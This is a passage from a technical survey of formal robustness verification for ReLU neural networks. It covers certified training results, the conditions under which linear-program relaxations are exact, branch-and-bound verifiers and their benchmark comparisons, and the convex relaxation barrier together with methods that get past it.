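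To test the trained networks, they compared the proven error with the error under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the box in search of a misclassified input. The true worst-case error lies between the two. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and HAR (recordings of human activity).

| Data and ε | Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Provable error bound |
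|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

On MNIST, Wong and Kolter proved an error bound of 5.82%, far below the 35% of the only other robust bound they knew of. Their network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. Training it took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

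The 100% bound for the normally trained MNIST network is vacuous, since no error rate can exceed it. Looseness is only part of the reason, because PGD already fools this network on 81.68% of the images. For correctly classified images, Wong and Kolter could still certify the network at a smaller ε, up to around 0.007, compared with around 0.1 after robust training.

### Robust training leaves few unstable neurons

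Robust training improves the bound partly by reducing the number of unstable neurons. Wong and Kolter counted the stable and unstable neurons of the robust MNIST network on training images. In the first layer, more than half of the neurons were always off on average, and relatively few were unstable. In the third, 90% were always off and very few were unstable. An unstable neuron can lower J directly through the term l·max(ν, 0), which is probably why training tends to make neurons stable.

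J is faster to compute when few neurons are unstable. It is also tighter, because the fixed α applies only to unstable neurons. Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for three versions of the MNIST network. J was extremely close to the optimum after robust training, and much further from it with random weights or after standard training.

Later measurements by Salman and colleagues agree. For a small MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method at ε = 0.1, the provable error was 18.32% with J and 17.24% when linear programs were solved for the margin and all values of l and u. With standard training, the same architecture had provable errors of 75.85% and 65.70%, respectively, at ε = 0.03.

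But training can also make the bound tight by producing a worse network. Wong and Kolter trained networks with one hidden layer on HAR at several values of ε. At ε = 0.25, the bound was almost exact: the provable error was 64.47%, and a one-step gradient attack produced an error of 64.24%. However, the ordinary test error was 47.66%, compared with 9.20% at ε = 0.05.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

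Training a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness is now called certified training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that methods based on interval arithmetic currently give the best results, even though Wong and Kolter's bound is much tighter and they had dismissed interval bounds as too loose.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also states that training with linear relaxations consistently does worse. It cites earlier work that attributes this to the loss, which tighter relaxations make less continuous and harder to optimise. A tight bound is useful for judging a finished network, but training also uses the bound to decide how to change the weights.

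Training on interval bounds alone makes networks easy to verify but much less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Leading methods therefore combine the interval loss with the loss on inputs found by an attack such as PGD. The combined loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so these methods verify the network after training, using branch and bound with tighter bounds such as those of α,β-CROWN.

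*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its method also trains the network to imitate the internal features of a teacher network trained only on attacked images. At ε = 2/255, the resulting networks classified 81.59% of the test images correctly and were provably robust on 64.43%. At ε = 8/255, the figures were 55.18% and 35.05%. Melis and colleagues instead train their network to imitate the teacher's output probabilities, and claim the best certified accuracy on several benchmarks.

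How much a verifier can certify still depends heavily on how the network was trained. At ε = 2/255, De Palma's teacher network classified 88.23% of the images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.26%. But with up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images he tested, compared with 64.4% for the network that learned from the teacher. Most of the teacher's apparent robustness may be real, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed.

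Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods with the same automated procedure and found more progress than expected at small ε. But performance has stalled at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where plain interval training is still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy has priority. De Palma's imitation method also left certified accuracy roughly unchanged in this setting, and he suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

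Published results may also be too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues always got worse results on CIFAR-10 when they tuned on separate images instead.

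## When the linear program gives the exact answer for a ReLU network

The optimum of the linear program is never above the true minimum of the margin, so to prove that the two are equal, we only need one allowed input at which the network's margin equals the optimum. Such an input exists if every neuron is stable, if minimizing the margin only pushes the outputs of unstable neurons down, or if the program's solution matches the values the network computes on that solution's input. When none of these conditions holds, a verifier can still get the exact answer by splitting every unstable neuron into its two phases and solving one linear program for each combination.

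### Every neuron is stable

If every neuron is stable, the linear program contains no triangle relaxations. Every feasible point then corresponds to an actual computation of the network, so the program's optimum is the true minimum.

If no pre-activation is exactly zero at the centre x₀ of the box, every neuron is stable when ε is small enough, and the linear program is then exact. For a neuron in the first hidden layer with incoming weights w and pre-activation z₀ at x₀, the pre-activation ranges from z₀ − ε‖w‖₁ to z₀ + ε‖w‖₁ over the box, so the neuron is stable as long as ε‖w‖₁ ≤ |z₀|. In later layers, each neuron's range also shrinks to a single value as ε goes to zero. At the values of ε that people want to verify, some neurons usually remain unstable, as a few did even in Wong and Kolter's robustly trained MNIST network.

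The verifier also has to detect that a neuron is stable. If the third neuron in the earlier example had z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 5, it would always be off, but interval arithmetic would give u = 3, so the verifier would add an unnecessary triangle. Bounds from linear programming give u = −1 and remove the triangle.

### The objective only pushes unstable neurons down

The upper side of the triangle can loosen the bound only if raising a neuron's output can lower the margin. If all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, including those from the last hidden layer to the margin, the linear program gives the exact minimum. The first-layer weights and all biases can have any sign.

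To see why, suppose we run the network on the input from any feasible point of the program. In the first hidden layer, the pre-activations agree, and the program's outputs are at least max(0, z), so they are no lower than the network's. The next weights are nonnegative, so the program's pre-activations in the next layer are also no lower than the network's. Because ReLU is nondecreasing, the same holds for that layer's outputs. Repeating this argument through the last layer shows that the program's margin is at least the network's margin at this input, so the program's optimum cannot be below the true minimum.

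The proof does not use the chord, so a program with only a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z at each unstable neuron would return the same answer. The bounds l and u would matter only for labelling neurons as stable. In Wong and Kolter's backward pass, every ν̂ at a hidden neuron is zero or negative, so the penalty for unstable neurons is zero.

There is also a geometric reason. In *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) list nonnegative weights of this kind as a sufficient condition for a ReLU network to be a convex function of its input. The inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z describe everything on or above the graph of ReLU, which is enough for minimising a convex function but not for maximising one. For example, if y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the program returns the true minimum of 0, but it returns a maximum of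 3 when the true maximum is 2.

Trained classifiers seldom meet the condition, because the margin subtracts the rival class's score, so neurons that raise that score usually have negative weights in the margin. The condition is more useful after some splitting, when only a few unstable neurons remain and the objective may push all their outputs down.

### The solution is a real computation

If the linear program's solution satisfies a = max(0, z) at every neuron, the network produces exactly these values on the solution's input, so the optimum is a margin that the network attains. This condition is easy to check, but only after solving the program.

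A slightly less strict check is to run the network on the solution's input and compare the actual margin with the program's optimum. If they are equal, the bound is exact, even if the solution has a wrong value at some neuron that does not affect the margin. If they differ, the true minimum lies between them. Some of Bunel and colleagues' methods use the actual margin as an upper bound on the minimum. If the actual margin is negative, the input is a counterexample and the search can stop.

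A failed check does not prove that the bound is loose. In the two-neuron example, where y = −a₁ − a₂, the program returns the exact minimum of −4, but more than one solution attains it. A solver may return x = (2, 2) with a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 0, which the network reproduces, or x = (2, −2) with a₁ = a₂ = 2, which fails the check because the network's actual output there is 0.

A linear programming solution that lies on the ReLU graph for only some neurons is also useful. While Ehlers's tool Planet searches over the phases of the neurons, it uses a linear program to minimize the sum of the outputs of the undecided ReLUs. This tends to put many of them exactly on the ReLU graph. Planet records that the phases of these neurons are compatible with the phases it has already fixed, and it can skip the linear program if the search tries them later. In a network without max-pooling, the solution can also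 rule out phases, because if the minimum sum is above zero, at least one of the undecided neurons must be active.

### One binary variable for each unstable neuron

The remaining way to get an exact answer is to describe ReLU exactly, using the variable δ from which Bunel and colleagues derived the triangle. Each unstable neuron gets its own δ, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) replace the chord. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and its optimum is the true minimum. Allowing every δ to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again.

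The constants affect this relaxation but not the exact answer. Some early verifiers replaced both |l| and u with M, the larger of the two. The relaxation's upper limit is then a ≤ (z + M)/2, the chord for the interval from −M to M. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 1.9, the chord's height at zero rises from 0.095 to 0.95. Bunel and colleagues describe this encoding's bounds as only slightly worse, but the encoding was slower in their tests on the ACAS collision-avoidance networks.

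The same framework can encode max-pooling. The verifier can use one binary variable for each input of the pooling node, with the variables constrained to sum to 1. It can also build the maximum from ReLUs, since max(v₁, v₂) = ReLU(v₁ − v₂) + ReLU(v₂ − l₂) + l₂, where l₂ is a lower bound on v₂.

Fixing every δ fixes every phase, so k unstable neurons lead to at most 2ᵏ linear programs without triangles. A search that also computes bounds for partial choices may solve up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs. Because the verification problem is NP-complete, nobody expects to avoid exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, many combinations of phases contradict each other, and a bound settles many others without further splitting.

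*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes another exact method, which computes the set of reachable values layer by layer from input to output. A stable neuron leaves the set in one piece, while an unstable neuron splits it in two. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the paper also offers an approximate version that uses the triangle relaxation and keeps a single set.

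A verifier can get exact answers on some regions before it has finished the others. Duan and colleagues prove that the upper and lower bounds in their framework are equal on a region once splitting has reduced the output there to a single affine function. Those bounds stay exact when other regions are split.

### A worked example

For x between −1 and 1, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) is 0 up to x = 0, equals x from 0 to ½, and stays at ½ afterwards. Its range is [0, ½].

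The first neuron has z₁ = x, with bounds −1 and 1, so its chord is a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. The second has z₂ = x − ½, with bounds −3/2 and ½, so its chord is a₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4. The lower bound uses the smallest a₁ and the largest a₂ that the constraints allow. It is the minimum of max(0, x) − (x + 1)/4, which is −¼ at x = 0. The upper bound uses the largest a₁ and the smallest a₂. It is the maximum of (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − ½), which is ¾ at x = ½. The program's range is therefore [−¼, ¾], twice as wide as the true one.

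Now suppose the verifier splits the first neuron at x = 0 and recomputes l and u on both sides:

- If x ≤ 0, then z₂ lies between −3/2 and −½. Both neurons are stable and off, so f = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then a₁ = x and z₂ lies between −½ and ½, which gives the new chord a₂ ≤ x/2. The lower bound is the minimum of x − x/2, which is 0. The upper bound is the maximum of x − max(0, x − ½), which is ½.

Together the two branches give the exact range, although the second neuron is still unstable for x ≥ 0. The other reasons for exactness apply on that branch. The chord bounds a₂ from above, and maximising the output makes a₂ as small as possible, so the chord doesn't affect the maximum. The minimum is at x = 0, where the new chord forces a₂ = 0, which is the neuron's actual value there.

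If the verifier keeps the old bounds l and u, the split helps less. For x ≤ 0, the old chord still allows a₂ = ¼ at x = 0, even though z₂ = −½ there and the neuron is off. The lower bound stays at −¼ on both branches, and only the upper bound improves.

| Splits | Bounds l and u | Range from the linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | [−¼, ¾] |
| At x = 0 | Original | [−¼, ½] |
| At x = ½ | Original | [0, ¾] |
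| At x = 0 | Recomputed | [0, ½] |
| At x = ½ | Recomputed | [0, ½] |
| At both points | Original | [0, ½] |

After splits at both points, no triangles are left, so the tightness of the bounds l and u no longer matters. Two neurons have four combinations of phases, but one requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ ½, which is impossible, so three linear programs suffice.

The function f has the same shape as hard tanh, a piecewise-linear approximation of tanh with two flat ends joined by a rising line. Antal and colleagues treat hard tanh as a single activation function. The convex hull of f's graph on this interval lies between heights 0 and ½, so relaxing f as one unit would have given the exact range without any split. The error of ¼ at each end of the range comes from relaxing two neurons separately when both depend on the same x.

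### Three verifiers, one algorithm

Reluplex extends the simplex method. Planet adds linear programs to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which searches for assignments to true-or-false variables. The verifiers of Bunel and colleagues use branch and bound, a method from optimisation. Bunel and colleagues show that all three run the same branch-and-bound loop of splitting the problem, bounding each part and searching for counterexamples.

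The tools differ in how they carry out these steps. The last column describes BaBSB, which did best in Bunel and colleagues' tests on small networks.

| | Reluplex | Planet | BaBSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on an unstable ReLU | a ≤ u | The chord | The chord |
| What it splits | A ReLU | A ReLU | The range of one input |
| How it chooses | Takes a ReLU that it has had to repair too often | Follows the SAT solver's general heuristic | Takes the input whose split most improves a quick bound |
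| How it finds counterexamples | Repairs violated ReLUs one by one | Waits until every phase is fixed | Runs the network on random inputs |

Reluplex and Planet also use contradictions to rule out further combinations of phases. When a set of phases is impossible, Planet looks for a small subset that is already impossible and never tries that subset again. To find one, it gives each phase constraint a slack variable that measures how far the solution violates the constraint. It then minimises the total slack, forbids slack in the constraint that used the most, and repeats until the program has no solution. The constraints without slack now contradict each other, and there are often only a few of them. In the example above, once a verifier finds that x ≤ 0 and x ≥ ½ are incompatible, it can discard every larger combination containing both.

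If we treat the tools as one algorithm, we can exchange their parts. BaBSB takes its relaxation from Planet and its splitting rule from Wong and Kolter's dual bound. For each input coordinate, it halves the range and computes the dual bound J on both halves. It then splits the coordinate for which the smaller of the two bounds is largest. A loose dual bound is acceptable here because it is only used to rank the coordinates. After the split, BaBSB recomputes l and u on each half with linear programs.

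This rule takes a lot of computation for images, which have hundreds or thousands of input coordinates. For them, Bunel and colleagues developed BaBSR, which splits ReLUs instead and scores all of them in a single backward pass. Splitting a neuron replaces its ν in the pass with either 0 or ν̂. This changes the neuron's bias term and, if ν̂ is positive, removes the neuron's penalty of ν̂ times the vertical gap. The score adds the removed penalty to the smaller of the two possible changes in the bias term and takes the absolute value of the sum. It leaves out the effects on earlier layers.

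For the lower bound on f, BaBSR scores the first neuron 0 and the second ¼, so it would split at x = ½. For the upper bound, it scores them ½ and ⅜, so it would split at x = 0. The table of ranges shows that these are the splits that make the respective bounds exact even with the original l and u.

### The experiments of Bunel and colleagues

Each method had two hours on a single processor core for each of the 188 properties of the ACAS networks. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools, settled 149 properties (79.26%). BaBSB settled 185 (98.40%), each within one hour, and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

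BaBSB won by examining far fewer subproblems, although each one took longer:

| Method | How it works | Average time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | Splits the most promising input, recomputes l and u | 1.81 s |
| BaB | Splits the input with the widest range, recomputes l and u | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | Splits the first undecided ReLU, recomputes l and u | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | Uses the looser limit a ≤ u | 0.30 s |
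| MIPplanet | Gives the binary encoding to Gurobi, with l and u from the triangles | 0.017 s |
| Planet | Computes its triangles once | 0.0015 s |

BaBSB and BaB differ only in which input they split, and BaBSB's choice reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of about ten. BaB and reluBaB performed similarly, so splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference. Recomputing l and u, which gave reluBaB its advantage over Planet, explains much of the rest of the gap. The clamp function f shows the same effect on a small scale.

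The comparison is not entirely fair to the older tools. Reluplex and Planet used the free solver GLPK, whereas the other methods used Gurobi, which may be faster. Planet also did worse because it did not search for counterexamples early. In the first version of the study, Bunel and colleagues report that Planet settled none of the false ACAS properties.

The ranking changed for larger networks. The 2020 study added two convolutional MNIST networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, one with 4,804 activation units and a reduced one with 1,226. Solving a single linear program took more than two seconds on the larger network and 0.17 seconds on the smaller. Bunel and colleagues first tested all methods on easy properties, those that MIPplanet could settle within 100 seconds. With the same time limit, Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB failed on all of them, and BaBSB did much worse than MIPplanet.

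BaBSR, which had the best overall results on these networks, takes the better of the interval bounds and Wong and Kolter's bounds for l and u, rather than recomputing them with linear programs. It solves one linear program for the output of each subproblem. It clearly beat MIPplanet on the larger network but lost narrowly on the hardest properties of the smaller one. Bunel and colleagues suspect that its scores become unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, each linear program took so long that the search never made that many splits.

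No single choice of bounds and splits was best in every test. On 81 small synthetic networks whose neurons within a layer were nearly copies of each other, MIPplanet did best, the methods that split inputs did worst, and BaBSR also did poorly. Splitting one neuron in such a network almost determines the phases of its copies, but BaBSR's score is calculated as if the other neurons stayed unchanged.

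### Splitting in current verifiers

By 2020, solving the linear programs had become the main bottleneck, and Bunel and colleagues suggested computing bounds on graphics processors. The backward passes described in the previous section compute bounds this way. *Beta-CROWN* includes the split constraints in these passes and reports running up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. When it also optimises the bounds of intermediate layers, its final bounds are generally tighter than those of a typical verifier that solves linear programs with the split constraints.

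This approach still leads the field. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN took first place among 13 tools. The competition had 3,618 problems across 30 benchmarks. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, which made guessing a poor strategy. One benchmark has 186 problems on collision-avoidance networks of the ACAS family. Its time limits add up to six hours, an average of just under two minutes per problem, whereas Bunel and colleagues allowed two hours per problem on a much slower machine.

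The older ideas remain in use beside the faster bounds. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN passes the binary encoding to an integer programming solver, using l and u computed by α-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines bound propagation, integer programming and branch and bound on graphics processors. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, which is broadly consistent with the 2020 experiments.

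Many problems can be solved without splitting. SuperSimple, a minimal entry, searches for a counterexample with PGD and then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN. If the bound is too loose, it stops without an answer. It still finished ninth, ahead of some tools that do split, partly because it entered every benchmark and the score adds up the results on all of them. nnenum, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, entered only 12 benchmarks and finished eleventh.

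The equalities above hold in real arithmetic, but solvers and networks use rounded numbers, so a solver's answer can still be wrong. When Bunel and colleagues used an integer programming solver to find any input with an output of at most zero, it sometimes returned false counterexamples because of the large constants in the encoding. Only the variant that minimised the output solved all 500 of Ehlers's collision problems correctly.

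The competition has the same difficulty. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both be counted correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a reference program. If the output meets its constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict can still depend on the numerical details of how the network runs when an input is extremely close to the boundary.

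## Why the relaxation stays loose on many ReLU networks, and by how much

When none of the conditions for exactness holds, the linear program's bound can be far below the true minimum, even though each triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of its neuron. A triangle relates one neuron's pre-activation z to its output a, but it doesn't capture which inputs produced z or how the outputs of different neurons vary together.

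### One neuron on the unit square

Suppose a neuron outputs a = ReLU(z), where z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Then z ranges from −1 to 1, so the chord gives the upper bound a ≤ (z + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2. At the corner (1, 0), this bound allows a = ½, although the true output is 0.

A tighter upper limit is a ≤ min(x₁, x₂). It holds because neither input exceeds 1, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most x₁ and at most x₂. At (1, 0) it forces a = 0. Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the limits on the inputs, it describes the convex hull of the neuron's graph over the square. The hull's volume is 1/6, half that of the region the triangle allows.

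Any convex set that contains the graph must allow a = ½ at (½, ½), because that point is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 1. The triangle has to allow the same outputs wherever z is the same, and z = 0 at both (½, ½) and (1, 0), so it must also allow a = ½ at (1, 0). The hull contains only the true output, 0, at (1, 0), because a corner of the square is not an average of other points in the square.

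The difference loosens the bound on a margin. If y = x₁ − a, the true minimum over the square is 0, but the linear program returns −½ at the corner (0, 1).

### Neurons that share inputs

In the altered example from the first section, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and y = a₂ − a₁. The linear program returns −2, but the true minimum is 0. In the network, a₂ = 2a₁ for every input, but the triangles allow a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.

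Replacing each triangle with the hull over the neuron's inputs does not help here. The first neuron's hull gives a₁ ≤ min(x₁, x₂) + 2, which still allows a₁ = 2 at the origin. The second neuron's hull still allows a₂ = 0. Only a constraint that involves both outputs, such as a₂ = 2a₁, can exclude this false combination.

### Gaps that grow with depth

A network can compute the maximum of two numbers with one ReLU, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the chord gives the bound ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the linear program's upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound reaches 3/2 at (1, 1), while the true maximum over the square is 1.

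To include a third input, the network applies the same formula to max(x₁, x₂) and x₃. The program allows the first maximum to be as large as 1.5, so its bound on the second is 1.9. If the bound after some layer is U, the next layer raises it by 1/(1 + U), which gives bounds of 1.5, 1.9, 2.24 and 2.55 for two, three, four and five inputs. For 100 inputs the bound is about 13, while the true largest value is still 1. The program gives these bounds even with the tightest l and u that linear programming can provide.

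Salman and colleagues point out that in networks with several hidden layers, the linear program's feasible set is larger than the convex hull of the network's true computations, even with the tightest l and u and the convex hull at every neuron.

### One limit for primal and dual methods

No method that relaxes each neuron separately can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the program that uses the convex hull at every neuron, provided both compute l and u in the same way. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to Wong and Kolter's bound, CROWN, and α-CROWN without splitting.

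Taking the dual of the original problem instead of the dual of its relaxation does not get around the barrier. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* introduced this method, which keeps the exact activation function σ and attaches a weight to each equation a = σ(z). Salman and colleagues prove that the two duals have the same optimum, so keeping σ exact does not make the best bound any tighter.

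Once the weights are fixed, the minimisation over the neurons separates into one problem for each neuron, which is to minimise a linear function of z and σ(z) for z between l and u. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull, so keeping the exact curve does not tighten the relaxation.

This argument does not depend on the shape of σ. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows. For a tanh network, the common limit is the optimum of a convex program whose feasible region has curved boundaries, rather than of a linear program.

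The theorem does not cover splitting or semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices that can capture interactions between the neurons of a layer. According to Salman and colleagues, semidefinite relaxations are tighter than the layer-by-layer relaxation in some cases and looser in others, such as when a layer has only one neuron.

### How far the barrier is from the truth

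Salman and colleagues tested whether the barrier matters in practice, which the theorem does not establish. They solved the program exactly, including the linear programs for l and u. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 took more than 22 CPU-years.

They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound, PGD attacks and an integer programming solver. As in Wong and Kolter's tests, the true error lies between the error under PGD and the upper bound from a relaxation. The integer programming solver was stopped after one hour, so it gives only a range where it didn't finish. The table shows results for one MNIST architecture with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

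| Training | ε | Error under PGD | True error, from the integer solver | Upper limit from the best linear program | Upper limit from the dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
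| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the normally trained network at ε = 0.03, PGD finds errors on 20.37% of the images, while the best linear program only guarantees an error of at most 65.70%. A weak attack could explain part of this gap, since the true error may be as high as 48.67%, but the program still overstates the error by at least 17 percentage points. The evidence is clearer at ε = 0.02, where the integer solver left few images undecided and the program's bound is almost twice the highest possible true error.

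At ε = 0.03, solving the linear program exactly closes less than a fifth of the gap between the quick dual bound and the PGD result.

The results for the networks trained on the dual bound are very different. At ε = 0.1, the integer solver finished on every image and found a true error of 14.45%, compared with 17.24% from the linear program. At ε = 0.3, the two figures are only 0.32 points apart, but the network misclassifies 39.22% of the images even without an attack.

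A second experiment, the only one to include CIFAR-10, estimated the smallest ε at which an image has a counterexample. For ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues compared the largest ε that each relaxation could certify with the smallest ε at which PGD found a counterexample. On MNIST, the PGD value was 1.5 to 5 times the certified value for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the dual bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. These ratios are rougher evidence than the error rates because ten images is a small sample and PGD may miss closer counterexamples.

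### Hulls over the inputs of a neuron

One way past the barrier, suggested by the unit-square example, is to relax a neuron as a function of all its inputs instead of z alone. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, give the complete list of inequalities for the convex hull of this function's graph when each input has its own lower and upper bound. Anderson and colleagues had earlier obtained the same hull from an integer programming formulation that needs an extra variable for every neuron.

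The convex hull over a neuron's inputs can be tighter than the triangle by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs between 0 and 1, where n is even, and has a bias of −n/2. At a corner of the input box where half of the inputs are 1 and the others 0, z = 0 and the true output is 0. The hull is exact at every corner, so it allows only 0 here, while the triangle allows outputs up to n/4, which is 25 for a neuron with 100 inputs.

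The difficulty is the number of inequalities. The upper side of the hull needs at most two for a neuron with two inputs but can need 1,260 for one with ten, and the maximum grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A verifier can avoid writing them all down by starting with the triangles, solving the linear program, and adding only inequalities that the solution violates.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find the most violated inequality quickly. If all weights are positive, the procedure starts with every input at its upper bound. It then moves inputs to their lower bounds one at a time, beginning with the input whose value in the solution is closest to its lower bound relative to its range, and stops before z would become negative. The inputs it has moved and the one at which it stopped determine the inequality. In the unit-square example with the solution at (1, 0), it moves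 x₂ to 0, which makes z = 0. Moving x₁ as well would make z = −1, so it stops and returns a ≤ x₂, which excludes the false output of ½. For inputs with negative weights, the two bounds swap roles. Sorting the inputs takes slightly more than linear time, but a refined version of the procedure runs in linear time.

They built two verifiers on this procedure. OptC2V adds the violated inequalities to the linear program in three rounds. FastC2V starts from the straight lines that DeepPoly uses and makes a backward pass to find the worst input. It then makes a forward pass to compute the corresponding value at every neuron, replaces the chord with a violated inequality wherever there is one, and recomputes the bound.

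The tests used the first 1,000 test images, excluding those each network misclassified. The next table shows how many images each method verified on four of the seven networks. The first two are fully connected networks trained without attacks, with sizes given as layers × neurons per layer. The last row counts the images for which a gradient attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could verify more.

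| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST, 9 × 200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST, large convolutional, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, small convolutional, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 652 | 359 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 392 | 691 | 390 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 307 | 743 | 373 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 528 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| No attack found | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

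On the 6 × 100 network, OptC2V verified more than twice as many images as the triangle program. FastC2V, which solves no linear programs, verified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks. On the 9 × 200 network, FastC2V took 57 seconds per image, while the triangle program took 2,825 seconds and OptC2V 3,451. A verifier can therefore pass the barrier and take less time. On the 6 × 100 network, though, almost half of the images on which the attack failed were not verified by any method in the table.

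### Hulls over groups of neurons

The kPoly method in the table uses the k-ReLU relaxation, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019. This relaxation jointly constrains the pre-activations and outputs of up to k unstable neurons in the same layer. PRIMA, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, also relaxes groups of neurons, and it approximates their convex hulls so that it scales to larger networks.

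In the altered example, joint constraints raise the bound from −2 to the exact minimum of 0, because the joint hull of the two neurons includes the equation a₂ = 2a₁. But the unit-square example has only one neuron, so k-ReLU gives the triangle again. The methods correct different errors, which is consistent with their similar scores. kPoly verified more images than OptC2V on the 6 × 100 network and fewer on the 9 × 200 network. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

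Computing joint constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes joint constraints for only two or three neurons, all in one layer. It chooses them by adapting a rule that verifiers use to decide where to split, because such rules are already designed to find the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bound most.

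For the chosen neurons, the method bounds sums and differences of the outputs, each corrected by a multiple of its pre-activation. Two neurons give four sign combinations. Three give 20, including those that involve only two of the neurons, and four would give 72, so the method stops at three. To find the constant in each inequality, it computes a bound for every combination of the neurons' phases and keeps the weakest. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten l and u throughout the network.

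Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou, an existing verifier, and ran it once before the search. They compared it with DeepPoly, used the same way, and with a version that relaxes groups of neurons in every layer. All networks were small and trained on MNIST, and each problem had a time limit of just under four hours. LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs.

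| Activations and size | Problems | Solved with DeepPoly | With a few neurons relaxed jointly | With groups in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
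| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

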